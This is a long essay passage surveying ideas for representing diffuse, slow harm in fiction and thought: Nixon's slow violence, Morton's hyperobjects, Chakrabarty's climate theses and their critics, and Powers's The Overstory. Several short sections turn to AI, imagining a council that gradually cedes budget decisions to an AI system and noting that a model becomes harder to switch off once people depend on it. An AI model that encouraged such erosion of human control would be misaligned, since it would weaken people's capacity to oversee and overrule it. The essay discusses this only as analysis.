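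Conventional killing soon followed. After a rally against Shell in January 1993, the police razed 27 villages and 2,000 Ogoni died, by Nixon's figures. In November 1995 the military government executed Saro-Wiwa and eight other men, which caused an outcry in Britain, France and South Africa. An execution is easier to report as news than a cassava field soaked in oil.

Wangari Maathai drew attention to slow violence by planting trees. Her Green Belt Movement began organising rural women in Kenya to plant them in the late 1970s. Where others had cleared the forests, rain and wind carried off the topsoil, and women had to walk farther for water and firewood. It is hard to stage a confrontation with soil erosion, but in 1998 Maathai could confront the government. President Daniel arap Moi's administration was felling parts of Karura Forest, public land that supplied Nairobi with water, and selling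 the plots to ministers and friends who wanted to build golf courses and hotels. When Maathai and her followers arrived with oak saplings, guards attacked them with clubs, whips and machetes and left Maathai bleeding from the head. The anger spread to Nairobi's students, and the government had to back down.

Nixon remarks that slow violence "typically occurs in the passive voice". People say that soil is lost and forests are cleared without saying who did it. At the Green Belt Movement's protest in Karura Forest, anyone could see who was planting trees and who was hitting the planters. Saplings also grow slowly, so they gave the movement an image of gradual good to contrast with the harm.

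A writer's fame can draw attention to slow violence in a similar way, but people may focus on the writer instead of the cause. The novelist Arundhati Roy wrote essays against the Sardar Sarovar Dam on India's Narmada River, and readers abroad learned from them about villagers who stood to lose their land. Nixon reports that some people in India praised her for using her celebrity to help the poor, while others accused her of serving herself.

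These techniques may not help much with a catastrophe that has no agent. Sinha, Saro-Wiwa and Maathai each had an opponent, and they worked partly by exposing a culprit whom distance or delay had hidden. A 1995 World Bank report found that oil producers in Nigeria flared 76% of the gas that came up with the oil, compared with 0.6% in the United States, so someone had evidently decided that this was acceptable in Nigeria. Carson's fable is closer to the story of the bookkeeper and her car, since it ends by saying that the townspeople had done it themselves.

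### Out of sight to whom?

Nixon defines slow violence as occurring "out of sight", and *Slow violence and toxic geographies* (Davies, 2019) asks to whom it is out of sight. Thom Davies, a geographer, did fieldwork between 2016 and 2018 in Freetown, Louisiana, a settlement that former slaves founded in 1872. It lies in what some residents and activists call Cancer Alley, an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries.

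A woman Davies calls Daisy had lived for seven decades on land that had belonged to her family since 1878. When she spoke to him, 118 large storage tanks stood within two miles of her home, and she said the grass no longer got as green as it used to. Other residents described vegetables that failed to sprout and birds and frogs that had disappeared. They also showed him cracks around their doorframes, which they blamed on industrial construction nearby. Davies often couldn't see the changes to the landscape himself. He calls this kind of knowledge "slow observation" and argues that the slowness makes it possible, because people who stay in one place for decades can compare its present with its past. However, people can also get used to each worse state in turn.

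Davies concludes from this that a lack of arresting stories is not why slow violence persists. Places like Freetown are full of such stories, but they "do not count" because officials and companies ignore the people who tell them. In 2016 a law clinic objected that a new methanol plant in the area would disproportionately affect black residents, contrary to the Civil Rights Act. The plant got its permits even though the clinic had put the complaint in its proper legal form.

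Davies concedes that people cannot sense some of the deadliest chemicals, and that the link between the plants and his interviewees' illnesses is contested. In Chile's Atacama region, toxic substances from mine tailings, the waste left after metal is extracted, spread through water, soil, air and food. Landherr studied three communities there in *(Non-)Knowledge, slow violence and latent conflicts over mine tailings* and reports that even those affected "are not necessarily aware" of the harm. The answer to Davies's question therefore depends partly on whether people can detect the poison. They can smell a refinery, but they may be unable to tell what is in their dust or drinking water.

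Nixon had already given a partial reply. In his introduction, he asks "Who gets to see, and from where?", and he treats disputes over violence as disputes over whose testimony carries authority. Most of his writer-activists tell outsiders about harm that the victims already know about. On this reading, "out of sight" means out of sight of newspapers, voters and shareholders. He doesn't say so in his definition, though, and a reader who knew only the definition could easily think that the victims didn't see what was happening to them.

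Nixon's remedy is better stories, but if Davies is right, a better story changes little until listeners are willing to believe the person telling it. Saro-Wiwa's experience gives some support to both views. Greenpeace and Amnesty turned him away at first, although he was describing a disaster that the Ogoni could see and smell. They began to support him after he had put the case in terms they already used and the police had begun killing people directly.

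### One victim and a statistic

Using a single victim to represent slow violence can also mislead. Suppose a town has 40 cases of cancer a year, a factory opens, and the number rises to 50. If the factory caused the increase, it made about ten of the 50 patients ill, but no doctor can say which ten. The Central European rain involved a similar uncertainty. A novelist who presents one patient as the factory's victim gives that case a certainty it wouldn't have in reality. Readers may also come to expect the effects of poisoning to be as visible as Animal's spine, and so overlook a slightly higher rate of an ordinary disease.

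Governments also decide who counts as a victim. After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, Ukrainians had to fit their life stories to official categories to get compensation. A woman might introduce herself as the mother of a sufferer and an evacuee from Zone Two. Nixon, who takes this from the anthropologist Adriana Petryna, adds that the zone boundaries kept changing. The payment might be only $5 a month, but after the economy collapsed, that could keep a family from starving.

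He defends the focus on a single victim by arguing that numbers also mislead. He thinks even the best social science about the very poor tends to turn them into an anonymous mass, while a novel can give one of them a voice and a sense of humour. He also points out that Sinha surrounds Animal with characters damaged in other ways, such as a singer with ruined lungs and a talkative two-headed foetus in a jar. Readers therefore see a range of injuries but don't learn how common they are.

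Sinha raises a related complaint, that books like his use the suffering of the poor to make comfortable readers feel concerned. At the start of the novel, a journalist wants Animal's story for a book. In *The Poor Remain*, Rickel reads Animal's response as an indictment of this man and connects it with literature that "mines sites of political violence for stories of suffering". Sinha's novel is open to the same charge, and Animal's insults don't entirely answer it.

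### Slow violence in writing about AI

Writers on artificial intelligence have mostly used the term "slow violence" for harms like those Nixon already described. These include the electricity and water that data centres use, and the mining and badly paid work in the supply chain. They also include data injustice, such as when faulty records or automated scores repeatedly disadvantage people who are already poor. A novelist could depict most of these harms much as Sinha depicted Bhopal, for example by showing a dry well or a woman whose benefits claim an automated system has rejected for the fifth time.

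Losing influence is a different sort of harm. A town council might ask an AI system to draft its budget and, after some years, pass every draft unchanged because the drafts are usually better than what the councillors would have written. Nobody would be ill, the water would be clean and taxes might even have gone down. But neither the councillors nor the people who elected them could really decide otherwise any more. Sinha's technique needs an injury that readers can see, and Carson's needs something that people would miss, such as birdsong.

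The word "violence" fits badly here too. Davies observes that it suggests brutality and intent, and warns that it loses force when writers apply it to every injustice. Using it for a council that willingly gives up its budget, one line at a time, would stretch it a long way. It also isn't obvious who in the town would notice the change, as Daisy noticed her grass.

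## What is a hyperobject, and is advanced AI one?

Nixon thinks people overlook slow harm because it is gradual and because few outsiders listen to the people it hurts. Another reason, according to Timothy Morton, is that some things are so spread out that nobody can see the whole of them, however carefully they look. Morton coined the word "hyperobject" for such things in *The Ecological Thought* (2010) and later devoted a book to the idea, *Hyperobjects* (2013). Artists and legal scholars have since adopted the word, and Adam McKay, who directed *Don't Look Up*, named his production company after it.

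Global warming is the main example of a hyperobject, and Morton insists that it is a single object rather than a process or a label for many separate storms and droughts. Nobody can point at it, though scientists can calculate it and plot it on a graph.

### Five properties

Hyperobjects are viscous, meaning that people can't get away from them. A family that leaves a flooded coast for the hills will face hotter summers there, and its moving van will add a little more carbon dioxide to the air. Morton's clearest example is nuclear waste, which people can't throw away. They can bury it under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, and Morton expects the waste to reach the groundwater.

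Hyperobjects are also nonlocal, so what a person meets in one place is never the hyperobject itself. Morton watches the sun on the solar panels of a Californian roof and sees light that global warming has made fiercer, but does not see global warming itself. For the same reason, a snowfall in Idaho doesn't disprove global warming. Morton compares this with the accounts of atomic bomb survivors in *Hiroshima*. One doctor, 1,650 yards from the centre of the explosion, saw only a flash reflected in a hospital corridor. No witness saw the whole bomb, and anyone close enough to see much more of it died. The term "nonlocal" comes from quantum physics, which Morton discusses for many pages before explaining that hyperobjects are not nonlocal in the quantum sense.

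Morton uses "temporal undulation" to describe how hyperobjects upset the human sense of time. By Morton's figures, 7% of the effects of global warming will still be occurring in 100,000 years, about 4,000 generations from now. Morton finds such a "very large finitude" harder to think about than eternity, because eternity is a single idea and 100,000 years is a quantity that someone might try to count. The word "undulation" comes from relativity, in which heavy bodies bend time, so that clocks run slightly faster in an airliner than on the ground. This effect is real but unrelated to why carbon dioxide lingers. The review *Hyperobjects by Timothy Morton* in Society and Space calls the book a "queasily vertiginous quest" to bring quantum theory and relativity into philosophy and art.

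Phasing means hyperobjects seem to come and go, because people only ever encounter a small part of them. Morton imagines an apple passing through a two-dimensional world. Its inhabitants would see a few dots, then a circle that grew and shrank, then nothing, but never the whole apple. In the same way, people see a hurricane in New Orleans one year and a drought in Russia another.

The word comes from "phase space", the set of all possible states of a system. If someone records the temperature, air pressure and humidity in a town at noon, each day is a point in three-dimensional space and a year is a trail of 365 points. The climate is the shape these trails make over decades, and anyone standing outside at noon is at only one point of it. Morton illustrates this with the Lorenz attractor, a figure like a folded eight, and describes it as a plot of weather events, but Edward Lorenz got it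 from three simplified equations for convection.

The last property, interobjectivity, means that things appear only through the marks they leave on other things. Morton's article *Poisoned Ground* (2013) gives the example of a dinosaur that steps in mud. The mud hardens, and 65 million years later a person sees a foot-shaped hole in a rock. People likewise know warming indirectly, from mercury in a thermometer, a lake that thaws early or a field of rotten tomatoes.

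### Hammers and raindrops

Much of this comes from object-oriented ontology, a school of philosophy that Graham Harman founded. Thiago Pinho's introduction to the interview *Timothy Morton* describes it as an attempt to consider the world from more than the human viewpoint. Harman began with Martin Heidegger's remark that a carpenter hardly notices a hammer until it breaks. Heidegger was writing about people and their tools, but Harman extended the point to all objects, arguing that none ever has full access to another. A person hammering encounters only part of the hammer, and so does the nail. Harman calls this "withdrawal", and on his view there is, in Morton's words, "hardly any difference between a person and a pincushion".

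Hyperobjects are hidden in the same way as pencils and raindrops, but the size of a hyperobject makes this obvious. Morton also thinks that hyperobjects exist independently of people's minds and scientists' models, so warming would be real even if nobody had ever measured it.

Robert Seguin, who reviewed the book in *Nature is What Hurts* (2016), has doubts about the philosophy but likes this way of describing warming. People who think of warming as a process tend to say that no one can blame it for a particular drought. If warming is an object, it can affect other objects, and a thousand-year flood is one of its effects.

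This lets novelists name a cause, but too easily. Morton writes that the raindrops falling on someone's head are "always a manifestation of global warming". If that is true of all rain, it doesn't help us tell a drizzle from the Central European downpour of September 2024, where scientists could estimate how much difference warming had made. Morton even suggests, in both the book and *Poisoned Ground*, that warming may have helped cause the Japanese earthquake of 2011 by changing the pressure of the ocean on the Earth's crust. This is speculation of a kind that scientists who study extreme weather work hard to avoid.

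### Art that doesn't try to show the whole

If nobody can see a whole hyperobject, an artist can't paint one. Morton therefore wants art whose form makes people feel what a hyperobject is like, and is less interested in art that is only about one.

Felix Hess's sound piece *Air Pressure Fluctuations* is a good example. Hess fixed microphones to the window of a New York apartment, recorded for five days and nights, and played the result back 360 times faster, so that it lasts 20 minutes. Traffic sounds like insects tinkling. Underneath it Morton hears a slow hum caused by changes in air pressure over the Atlantic. At normal speed, the hum is too low for humans to hear.

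Marina Zurkow's *Mesocosms* consists of two animations that each last more than 140 hours. One is set in Wink, Texas, beside a sinkhole left by oil drilling. Butterflies drift about while small figures in protective suits crawl across the land. Hardly anyone could sit through it all, so viewers look up at it from time to time, as they would at the weather.

A comic German cartoon, *Das Rad* ("The Wheel"), comes closest to telling a story. Two rocks chat while human civilisation rises and falls around them in fast motion. The film slows to human speed when a boy seems to invent the wheel, getting the idea from a piece of stone that one of the rocks has been idly spinning. The rocks can be characters in a plot thousands of years long because they live long enough to see it.

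Most of Morton's other examples are paintings, installations, poems and very loud music, including a band that Morton says has made Morton's own ears bleed. Seguin complains that this reduces art to a transmitter that overwhelms people. Morton's approach also offers little to a novelist who needs one event to cause another. Morton would probably not mind, having written that "in no sense then should art be PR for climate change". Morton sees art at present as a kind of mourning for the comforting idea of Mother Nature.

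### Objections

An obvious objection is that almost anything large qualifies as a hyperobject. Morton's list includes black holes, the Solar System, the Florida Everglades, all the plutonium on Earth, plastic bags and "the sum of all the whirring machinery of capitalism". Public Seminar's *From OOO to POO* (2015) suggests that an author's body of work might also be one. It finds that Morton's work reads best as poetry and has problems as theory.

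Morton answers that a thing is "hyper" only in relation to something else. A plastic bag is small beside a shopper but will outlast her by centuries. This is consistent, but it makes the word a comparison, like "long-lived", and long-lived things may have little else in common. For example, nobody can do anything about a black hole, but Morton reports that Joel Trexler, an ecologist who works in the Everglades, thinks people could restore them to their condition of fifty, a hundred or even a thousand years ago.

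Another objection is that the word "hyperobject" turns a political problem into something to marvel at. Morton's list also includes the Lago Agrio oil field in Ecuador. Texaco drilled in that region for decades, and in 1993 residents sued the company over the pollution. Describing the field as a viscous, nonlocal entity leaves out Texaco's role. Seguin notes that most of the hyperobjects he has listed are largely products of human action, and that Morton allows that capitalism might be one too.

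Seguin also accuses Morton of quietism, or accepting things as they are. He quotes a passage in which Morton considers driving a hybrid car, sneering at people who drive one, seizing the state, installing solar panels, building nuclear plants and immediately giving up fossil fuels. Morton finds fault with each and concludes that "every position is 'wrong'". But the faults are not equally serious. Solar panels take energy to make, as Morton says, but they produce far more than that over their lives.

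Morton replies that hope remains for ecological politics, and that believing the world will end "unless we act now" is one of the main things that stop people from engaging. Morton dates the end of the world to April 1784, when James Watt patented a steam engine, and hopes that people who see the catastrophe as already under way will stop waiting for it and start dealing with it. Morton also denies that contemplation is a retreat from politics. In *The uncanniness of climate*, Will Davies was still not sure why Morton wants to save anything, since Morton's reason isn't that people need a healthy environment to flourish. Neither Morton nor these critics offer evidence of what readers of the book went on to do.

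### Three things called AI

Morton has connected AI with hyperobjects in two different ways. The 2013 book describes industrial capitalism as "a primitive artificial intelligence of a sort", in which machines drive other machines and the whole system feeds on the people beneath it. In *Hyposubjects* (2021), written with Dominic Boyer, the example is Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to the technology news site ForkLog, Morton and Boyer call Skynet and the Matrix "a transcendent hyperobject" and contrast them with a robot vacuum cleaner, which they say knows only that it wants dirt. Skynet has a plan and an enemy, so the catastrophe in a story about it has an agent.

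Whether AI is a hyperobject depends a good deal on what a writer means by "AI". The term can refer to a single model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to the network of systems in use and the data centres that run them, or to the economy that comes to depend on that network.

Zeilinger (2022), in *AI Art as a Hyperobject-Like Portal to Global Warming*, applies Morton's properties to AI one at a time and concludes that it behaves "somewhat like" a hyperobject. He admits that this works only with some definitions of AI. His own is very broad and includes any assemblage of technologies and effects that people can meaningfully see as the result of intelligent behaviour. He is interested in art like *Asunder*, an installation by Tega Brain and two collaborators in which an AI system analyses environmental data and proposes ways to keep the Earth habitable, such as flattening mountain ranges or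 replacing whole cities with forest. Zeilinger thinks the absurd pictures help people grasp how hard global warming is to think about.

**Viscosity.** A single model is easy to escape, since a user can close the window and its owner can delete it. The network is stickier. Zeilinger points to recommendation systems, surveillance in public places and self-driving cars. An automated system may also sort the job application of someone who has never used a chatbot. The economy might be the stickiest, because a firm that gave up AI while its rivals kept it could go out of business.

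**Nonlocality.** A raindrop is not global warming, but each copy of a model on a server is the whole model. The network of data centres is more spread out, though each data centre has an address and an owner. Zeilinger brings in quantum computing here, which doesn't support his argument, since Morton's hyperobjects aren't nonlocal in the quantum sense. The economy is much more like the weather. When an insurance office closes, AI may have made the closure more likely, along with high interest rates and a bad manager, and a clerk who loses her job there can't easily tell how much each contributed.

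Of Morton's criteria for a hyperobject, AI fits **temporal undulation** least well. Zeilinger argues that AI systems can calculate events in the very distant past or future, but that doesn't make them long-lived, since a printed table of eclipses also covers centuries. He concedes that AI depends on electricity, hardware and human operators, any of which can fail, and so does not match Morton's description of hyperobjects as the "longest-lasting objects". Even an AI economy that lasted 500 years would be brief compared with plutonium. AI also changes quickly. A developer may replace a model within months, whereas nobody can feel a single year's warming, so a novelist writing about AI has less need to compress time than one writing about climate change.

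**Phasing.** A single model fits this criterion well. A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, in effect a position in a space with very many dimensions, but users see only the words that come out. Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty and Engaging the AI Hyperpharmakon*, give the example of a user who types that a government introduced emergency border controls and stops at "because". The model calculates likely next words, perhaps "security" or "migration", without checking what the government did. They add that even developers can't fully retrace how a model's internal representations develop, and that the tools for studying them yield only fragments. Still, an engineer can record every number inside a model while it answers and then repeat the question, neither of which is possible with the atmosphere.

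**Interobjectivity.** All three pass this test. People wrote most of the text a model learns from, so its answers are a sort of footprint left by those people, and Braun and Zanotti note that models also learn from text that models have produced. People know the network through screens and sensors, and the economy through wages and prices. But passing this test means little, because on Morton's account everything leaves footprints in everything else.

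The economy therefore fits the description of a hyperobject best, but it is the least new candidate, since Morton already listed the machinery of capitalism as one in 2013. AI would change this case mainly if it took over decisions that people now make, as in gradual disempowerment.

### Certainty, and who is selling it

Braun and Zanotti make a stronger claim than Zeilinger's. They call generative AI a "paradoxical hyperobject" because its makers design it to reduce uncertainty, but it creates more. It produces fluent answers and firm predictions, yet nobody fully understands how, and people begin to fear losing control of it. They trace the wish for certainty back to the Greek alphabet, which broke speech into standard units that people could rearrange, as a language model rearranges fragments of text. They accept that the alphabet is not a technical ancestor of AI.

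European Union law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Braun and Zanotti think this makes an open-ended uncertainty look like a set of manageable categories. They would rather build regulation around "sandboxes", controlled trials in which authorities watch a system and adjust the rules as they learn, and they want ordinary citizens to take part. But regulators can also revise categories, and a company needs some category to start from when working out whether it may sell a product.

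Braun and Zanotti also begin by complaining that people discuss AI as a single, autonomous force without saying who is behind it. Calling AI a "hyperobject" encourages the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a project of the people who fund and develop it, who work through "networks of power and wealth" and try to maintain them. Those people can be identified. Braun and Zanotti do ask, near the end of their article, who owns AI systems and who benefits from them, but nothing in Morton's five properties leads to those questions.

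A single AI model is an especially poor candidate for a hyperobject. Its makers can copy it, inspect it and switch it off. Anyone can talk to it and get a reply, so a novelist can make it a character, which no one can do with the carbon dioxide over the Atlantic. A model is harder to switch off once people depend on it. A town council that uses an AI system to draft its budget could cancel the contract tomorrow, but it would probably renew if nobody on the staff remembered how to draft a budget.

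## Can anyone experience humanity as a geological force?

Morton thinks global warming is too spread out for anyone to see as a whole. Dipesh Chakrabarty raises a similar difficulty about its cause. Scientists report that humans collectively are changing the planet, but he argues that nobody can know what it is like to be that collective.

Chakrabarty was known as a historian of India and the after-effects of empire. In the 2000s he realised that twenty-five years of reading about Marxism, globalisation and colonialism had not prepared him for climate change. He wrote the first version of "The Climate of History: Four Theses" in Bengali for a Calcutta journal. The English version came out in *Critical Inquiry* in 2009, and Eurozine republished it that October. It had almost five thousand citations by early 2024, according to Mann's *Planetary Politics and the Climates of History* (2025).

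### The four theses

1. Human-caused climate change breaks down the old division between natural history and human history.
2. Historians have to rethink the story of modern freedom, because people won most of their freedoms while burning more and more fossil fuel, and became a geological force without knowing it.
3. Historians need to combine the history of capitalism with the much longer history of humans as a species.
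4. Combining them strains historical understanding itself, which relies on human experience, because nobody experiences being a species.

Historians had long defended the first thesis's division between natural and human history. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood held that natural events have no "inside", meaning no thoughts for a historian to recover, such as a general's reasons for crossing a river. Nature also seemed to change too slowly to matter. In 1938 Stalin wrote that Europe had gone through three social systems in 3,000 years while its geography had hardly changed. Warming upsets both ideas, since the climate now changes within a lifetime, partly through human action.

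Critics objected to Chakrabarty's third thesis in particular. He accepts that climate change has a great deal to do with capitalism, but he thinks a history of capitalism alone can't explain what people stand to lose. People could take up farming about ten thousand years ago only because the last ice age had ended and temperatures had settled in a range where grasses such as wheat and barley grew. Capitalism didn't create that range, and a socialist society would depend on it too.

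### Why nobody feels like a species

The fourth thesis matters most for storytelling. It depends on the difference between biological and geological agency. Anyone who eats or passes on a cold is a biological agent, and people have always been biological agents, both individually and collectively. But nobody is a geological agent alone. Warming the planet by one degree would take some 28 billion people, more than three times the number now alive, commuting like the bookkeeper for forty years.

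Chakrabarty agrees with Morton that people experience only particular effects of climate change, such as a hot summer or a flooded cellar. They can accept scientists' conclusion that these effects come partly from what people have done together, but driving to work doesn't feel like warming the planet.

A person might learn to identify with humankind, as people learn to love a country whose citizens they will mostly never meet, but Chakrabarty argues that she still wouldn't know what it is to be a species. A species is a biologist's category, and she belongs to hers just as a herring belongs to its own. "One never experiences being a concept", he writes. So when people say that "we" are warming the planet, they can infer who "we" are but can't experience being that "we".

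This last step is weaker than it seems. Nobody experiences being the concept "working class" either, yet Chakrabarty praises E. P. Thompson for reconstructing the experience of English workers. The difference may be that a weaver in 1820 could go to a meeting, share a grievance and name the employer who had cut his pay, while humanity as a whole has no such meetings and no employer to name.

Chakrabarty suggests that a shared sense of catastrophe might give people a kind of unity without a common identity, and he calls this "negative universal history". According to Mann, Ursula Heise objected that such a unity has "no positive content", and Chakrabarty conceded the point.

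### A force with no inside

Collingwood held that a historian understands an act by re-enacting the thought behind it. Most novelists ask something similar of their readers. Someone who has never been near Bhopal can imagine having Animal's bent back and being tired of journalists. But humanity as a geological force has no thoughts to re-enact, and no one has ever experienced being that force. Some novelists have tried making a group or a forest the main character, but they still have to invent its point of view.

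Chakrabarty compares climate change with nuclear war, which people once feared in much the same way. A nuclear war would have been a conscious decision by people in power. A novelist could show a president making that decision, but climate change has no equivalent scene because no one decided to warm the planet.

Chakrabarty also discusses Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us* (2007), which describes how the Earth would change if people suddenly vanished. To picture an empty New York, readers have to imagine themselves looking at it, which puts a person back into the scene. He calls the attempt "brilliant though impossible".

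### Who burned the coal

The word "humanity" can also hide who burned the fuel and who profited. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg (2014), two researchers at Lund University in Sweden, make this case in *The geology of mankind?*

Writers on the Anthropocene often trace the burning of coal back to the first humans who controlled fire. Malm and Hornborg think this explains nothing. Borrowing a comparison from the historian John Lewis Gaddis, they liken it to explaining the success of Japanese fighter pilots by saying that their remote ancestors evolved thumbs. People had used fire long before Britain switched to steam in the nineteenth century, and only the small minority who owned the mills and mines could install the engines. "At no moment did the species vote for it", Malm and Hornborg write. The owners were supplying a world market for cheap cotton cloth, using the labour of slaves in America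 and badly treated workers at home.

Emissions have stayed uneven since then. By their figures, the rich countries had 18.8% of the world's people in 2008 but had produced 72.7% of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. In the early twenty-first century, the richest 7% of people produced half of all emissions and the poorest 45% produced 7%, so the average person in the rich group produced about 46 times as much as the average person in the poor one.

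Malm and Hornborg deny that population growth makes the human species as a whole the cause of rising emissions. They point out that the number of people grew 6.6-fold between 1820 and 2010, while emissions grew about 655-fold, so emissions per person rose roughly a hundredfold. The rise looks so steep partly because few people burned coal in 1820. They also cite a finding that between 1980 and 2005 population tended to grow fastest where emissions grew slowest, and they conclude that causation is "out of the question". That conclusion is too strong, because an extra million people can add to a poor country's emissions even while a richer country's are rising faster.

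Their worry is partly political, because if warming came from human nature, nobody could do much about it. They suggest that the Anthropocene might be a useful idea for polar bears who want to know which species is ruining their habitat, but that it doesn't help people challenge the businesses responsible. In *Does Anthropocene Science Blame All Humanity?* (Common Dreams, 2015), a defender of the scientists replied that such fears were understandable but overstated, and came more from preconceptions about the word than from the scientists' work.

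### Chakrabarty's replies

Chakrabarty anticipated the objection. In the 2009 essay he asked why the world's poor should share the blame, and he denied that anything in human nature had made the Anthropocene inevitable. He wrote that people "stumbled into it", and that socialist states had burned fossil fuel as readily as capitalist ones. The joke about thumbs applies to some of the scientists he was reading, but not to him.

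Dipesh Chakrabarty gave a fuller answer in two lectures at Yale, *The Human Condition in the Anthropocene* (2015). He used the Greek word *anthropos* for humans as a cause and the Latin *homo* for humans as a divided political body, whose members can be guilty or innocent. Scientists who call current warming "anthropogenic" mean that people caused it, unlike earlier episodes that came from volcanoes or shifting continents, but they don't use the word to blame anyone.

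This answers the charge of unfairness, but Malm and Hornborg are also arguing about causes. Ruling out nonhuman causes of climate change does not identify which humans caused it.

Chakrabarty adds that the poor are part of this history, even though they bear little responsibility for the emissions. Artificial fertilisers, pesticides, irrigation pumps and common medicines depend on fossil fuels. These products helped people, including the poor, to live longer and populations to grow, which put more pressure on other species.

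The sharpest exchange was over Chakrabarty's 2009 claim that this crisis, unlike the crises of capitalism, had "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". His examples were a drought in Australia and fires in wealthy parts of California. In response, Malm and Hornborg contrasted the black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and the Netherlands and Bangladesh as the sea rises. Others added that rich people have insurance and cars to flee in.

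In his reply, *Whose Anthropocene?* (2016), Chakrabarty agreed that the poor suffer more for now. But he found it odd that scholars on the left shared some rich people's belief that the rich will always be able to buy their way out of the crisis. The climate scientist James Hansen, by contrast, had feared for his own American grandchildren in *Storms of My Grandchildren*.

The two sides differ mainly in how far ahead they look. Chakrabarty chose his examples badly, because Californians with insured houses had something like a lifeboat in 2009. Whether their great-grandchildren will have one depends on how much the planet warms.

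### The globe and the planet

In later work, Chakrabarty distinguished the "globe" from the "planet", having noticed that "global" means something different in "globalisation" and "global warming". He uses "globe" for the world that people have made over roughly the past five hundred years through trade, empire and technology. The "planet" is the Earth as a system of air, rock, water and living things, in which humans appeared very late. He explains in CIMAM's *Dipesh Chakrabarty on how climate change upends long-standing ideas of modernity* that a historian can write about global capitalism without consulting a geologist, but nobody can understand the planet that way.

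He doesn't treat the globe and the planet as opposites. A cargo ship, for example, belongs to the globe because it has an owner, a flag and a crew who may be badly paid, and to the planet because it emits carbon dioxide, some of which will still be affecting the climate in 100,000 years.

In his Yale lectures, Chakrabarty compares how two climate scientists write about such stretches of time. In a textbook, Raymond Pierrehumbert imagines researchers ten million years from now, "whatever species they may be", puzzling over traces of the carbon people are releasing today. In *The Long Thaw*, David Archer asks readers how they would feel if the ancient Greeks had done good business for a few centuries and, as a result, the world still had stormier weather or a tenth less food today.

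Nobody in Pierrehumbert's version has anything to lose. Archer also covers thousands of years, but he lets readers imagine themselves as resentful descendants. Chakrabarty remarks that this works best on people who admire the Greeks. Still, Archer gets his readers to care without making them experience themselves as a species, and a novelist could do the same.

Mann, a geographer, doubts that the planet's time and human time differ only in length. He compares that idea to treating quantum mechanics as something that happens in a tiny version of everyday space. According to Mann, Chakrabarty hoped in 2021 for a new politics that would extend justice to nonhuman life and even to nonliving things. By 2023 Chakrabarty had given this up and accepted politics as "provincially and parochially human", a description that also fits most novels.

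### What survives

Malm and Hornborg show that it is misleading to say "humanity" built an economy on coal. They do not refute Chakrabarty's claim that nobody experiences being a species, and they could hardly disagree with it, since they call the species an abstraction themselves.

Their account does give novelists some characters with inner lives again. A mill owner in 1830 had reasons for buying a steam engine, and readers can imagine being him. But he was thinking about wages and cotton, and couldn't have known that his smoke would have anything to do with a flood two centuries later. (Executives who kept selling oil after scientists had warned them were not ignorant in this way.) A novel about him would still need a scientist or a narrator to connect the smoke to the flood.

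Chakrabarty says people can't experience humanity as a geological force. Many scholars have told him that fiction, film, music and painting can give people that experience. He stood by his claim in 2016, though he said he had meant it as a provocation. He also thought that even angry stories blaming the rich for everything might do some good.

### The vote on the Anthropocene

The Anthropocene has not become an official epoch. A working group of scientists proposed that it start in 1952, marked by fallout from hydrogen bomb tests, with the mud of a Canadian lake as the reference site. In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, with two abstentions, according to Barcelona's botanical institute, IBB-CSIC (2024). The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* records complaints by working group members about procedural irregularities.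 The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS, 2024) upheld the vote but still called the term "an invaluable descriptor of human impact".

This makes little difference to Chakrabarty's argument, which depends on what people have done to the climate, not on what geologists call the period. He pointed out in 2009 that the name was unofficial.

A storyteller might regret the result more, because the proposal would have given the story of climate change the starting point it lacks, with a specific year, bomb and lake. That precision also made the proposal controversial, since changes on this scale did not begin all at once in any single place, as The Conversation's *The Anthropocene is not an epoch* explains.

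## Can a novel follow a group, a species or a forest across centuries?

Chakrabarty argues that nobody can experience being a species, but a novelist can still try to tell a story about one. Some writers replace the single hero with a collective protagonist, such as a family, a village or a forest. Some extend the story well beyond a human lifetime. Many do both, because a story that spans 300 years needs either a character who lives that long or new characters to replace those who die.

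### A novel shaped like a tree

Richard Powers wanted trees to be the main characters of *The Overstory* (2018), which won the Pulitzer Prize. As he told Big Issue North's *Author Q&A* (2018), this "proved to be more of a challenge than I knew how to handle", so he put nine people at the centre instead. In Sierra's *In His New Novel, Richard Powers Writes From a Tree's Point of View*, he said that a novel needs humans at its centre. He also thinks people identify most easily with things that look like them, and that trees live on such a different timescale that it is hard even to notice them.

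The book has four parts, "Roots", "Trunk", "Crown" and "Seeds". "Roots" tells eight separate life stories, one of them shared by a married couple, and trees matter in all of them. Douglas Pavlicek survives a crash in the Vietnam War by falling into a tree, and Neelay Mehta falls out of one as a boy and never walks again. In "Trunk", five of the nine characters join protests against the felling of ancient redwoods in the American West and later burn logging equipment. An explosion kills one of them, Olivia Vandergriff. The survivors scatter in "Crown", and "Seeds" follows what they leave behind. Twenty years after the explosion, one of the group names another to the police, and that man goes to prison.

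A connection with trees brings these nine people into the same book, though they don't share a family, a town or a profession. Some of the trees were already old when Europeans first reached the continent.

Not every reader finds that enough. In *No Separate Thing Called Nature*, Powers told Wyatt that people who were moved by the activists sometimes asked, "What is Neelay doing in there?" Neelay designs computer games, later builds AI systems to study the Earth's living things, and never joins the group. Readers asked the same about Ray and Dorothy, a married couple whose life changes when a stroke paralyses Ray. Powers took the questions as a sign of engagement. They also suggest that readers expect one character's actions to affect the next character, and that a shared interest in trees doesn't replace this. The activists supply most of that connection. Their part of this unconventional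 novel has a fairly conventional plot, with opponents, a fatal night and a betrayal.

In *Organic Reformations in Richard Powers's The Overstory*, Garrett Stewart (2021) admits that the characters' psychology is thin but thinks Powers gains more than he loses. The characters have to learn to care less about their own personalities and more about a common purpose, so it would be odd to dwell on every private feeling. That is a good reason to keep some of them plain, but it works less well for Olivia, whose death matters to readers only if she has become a particular person to them.

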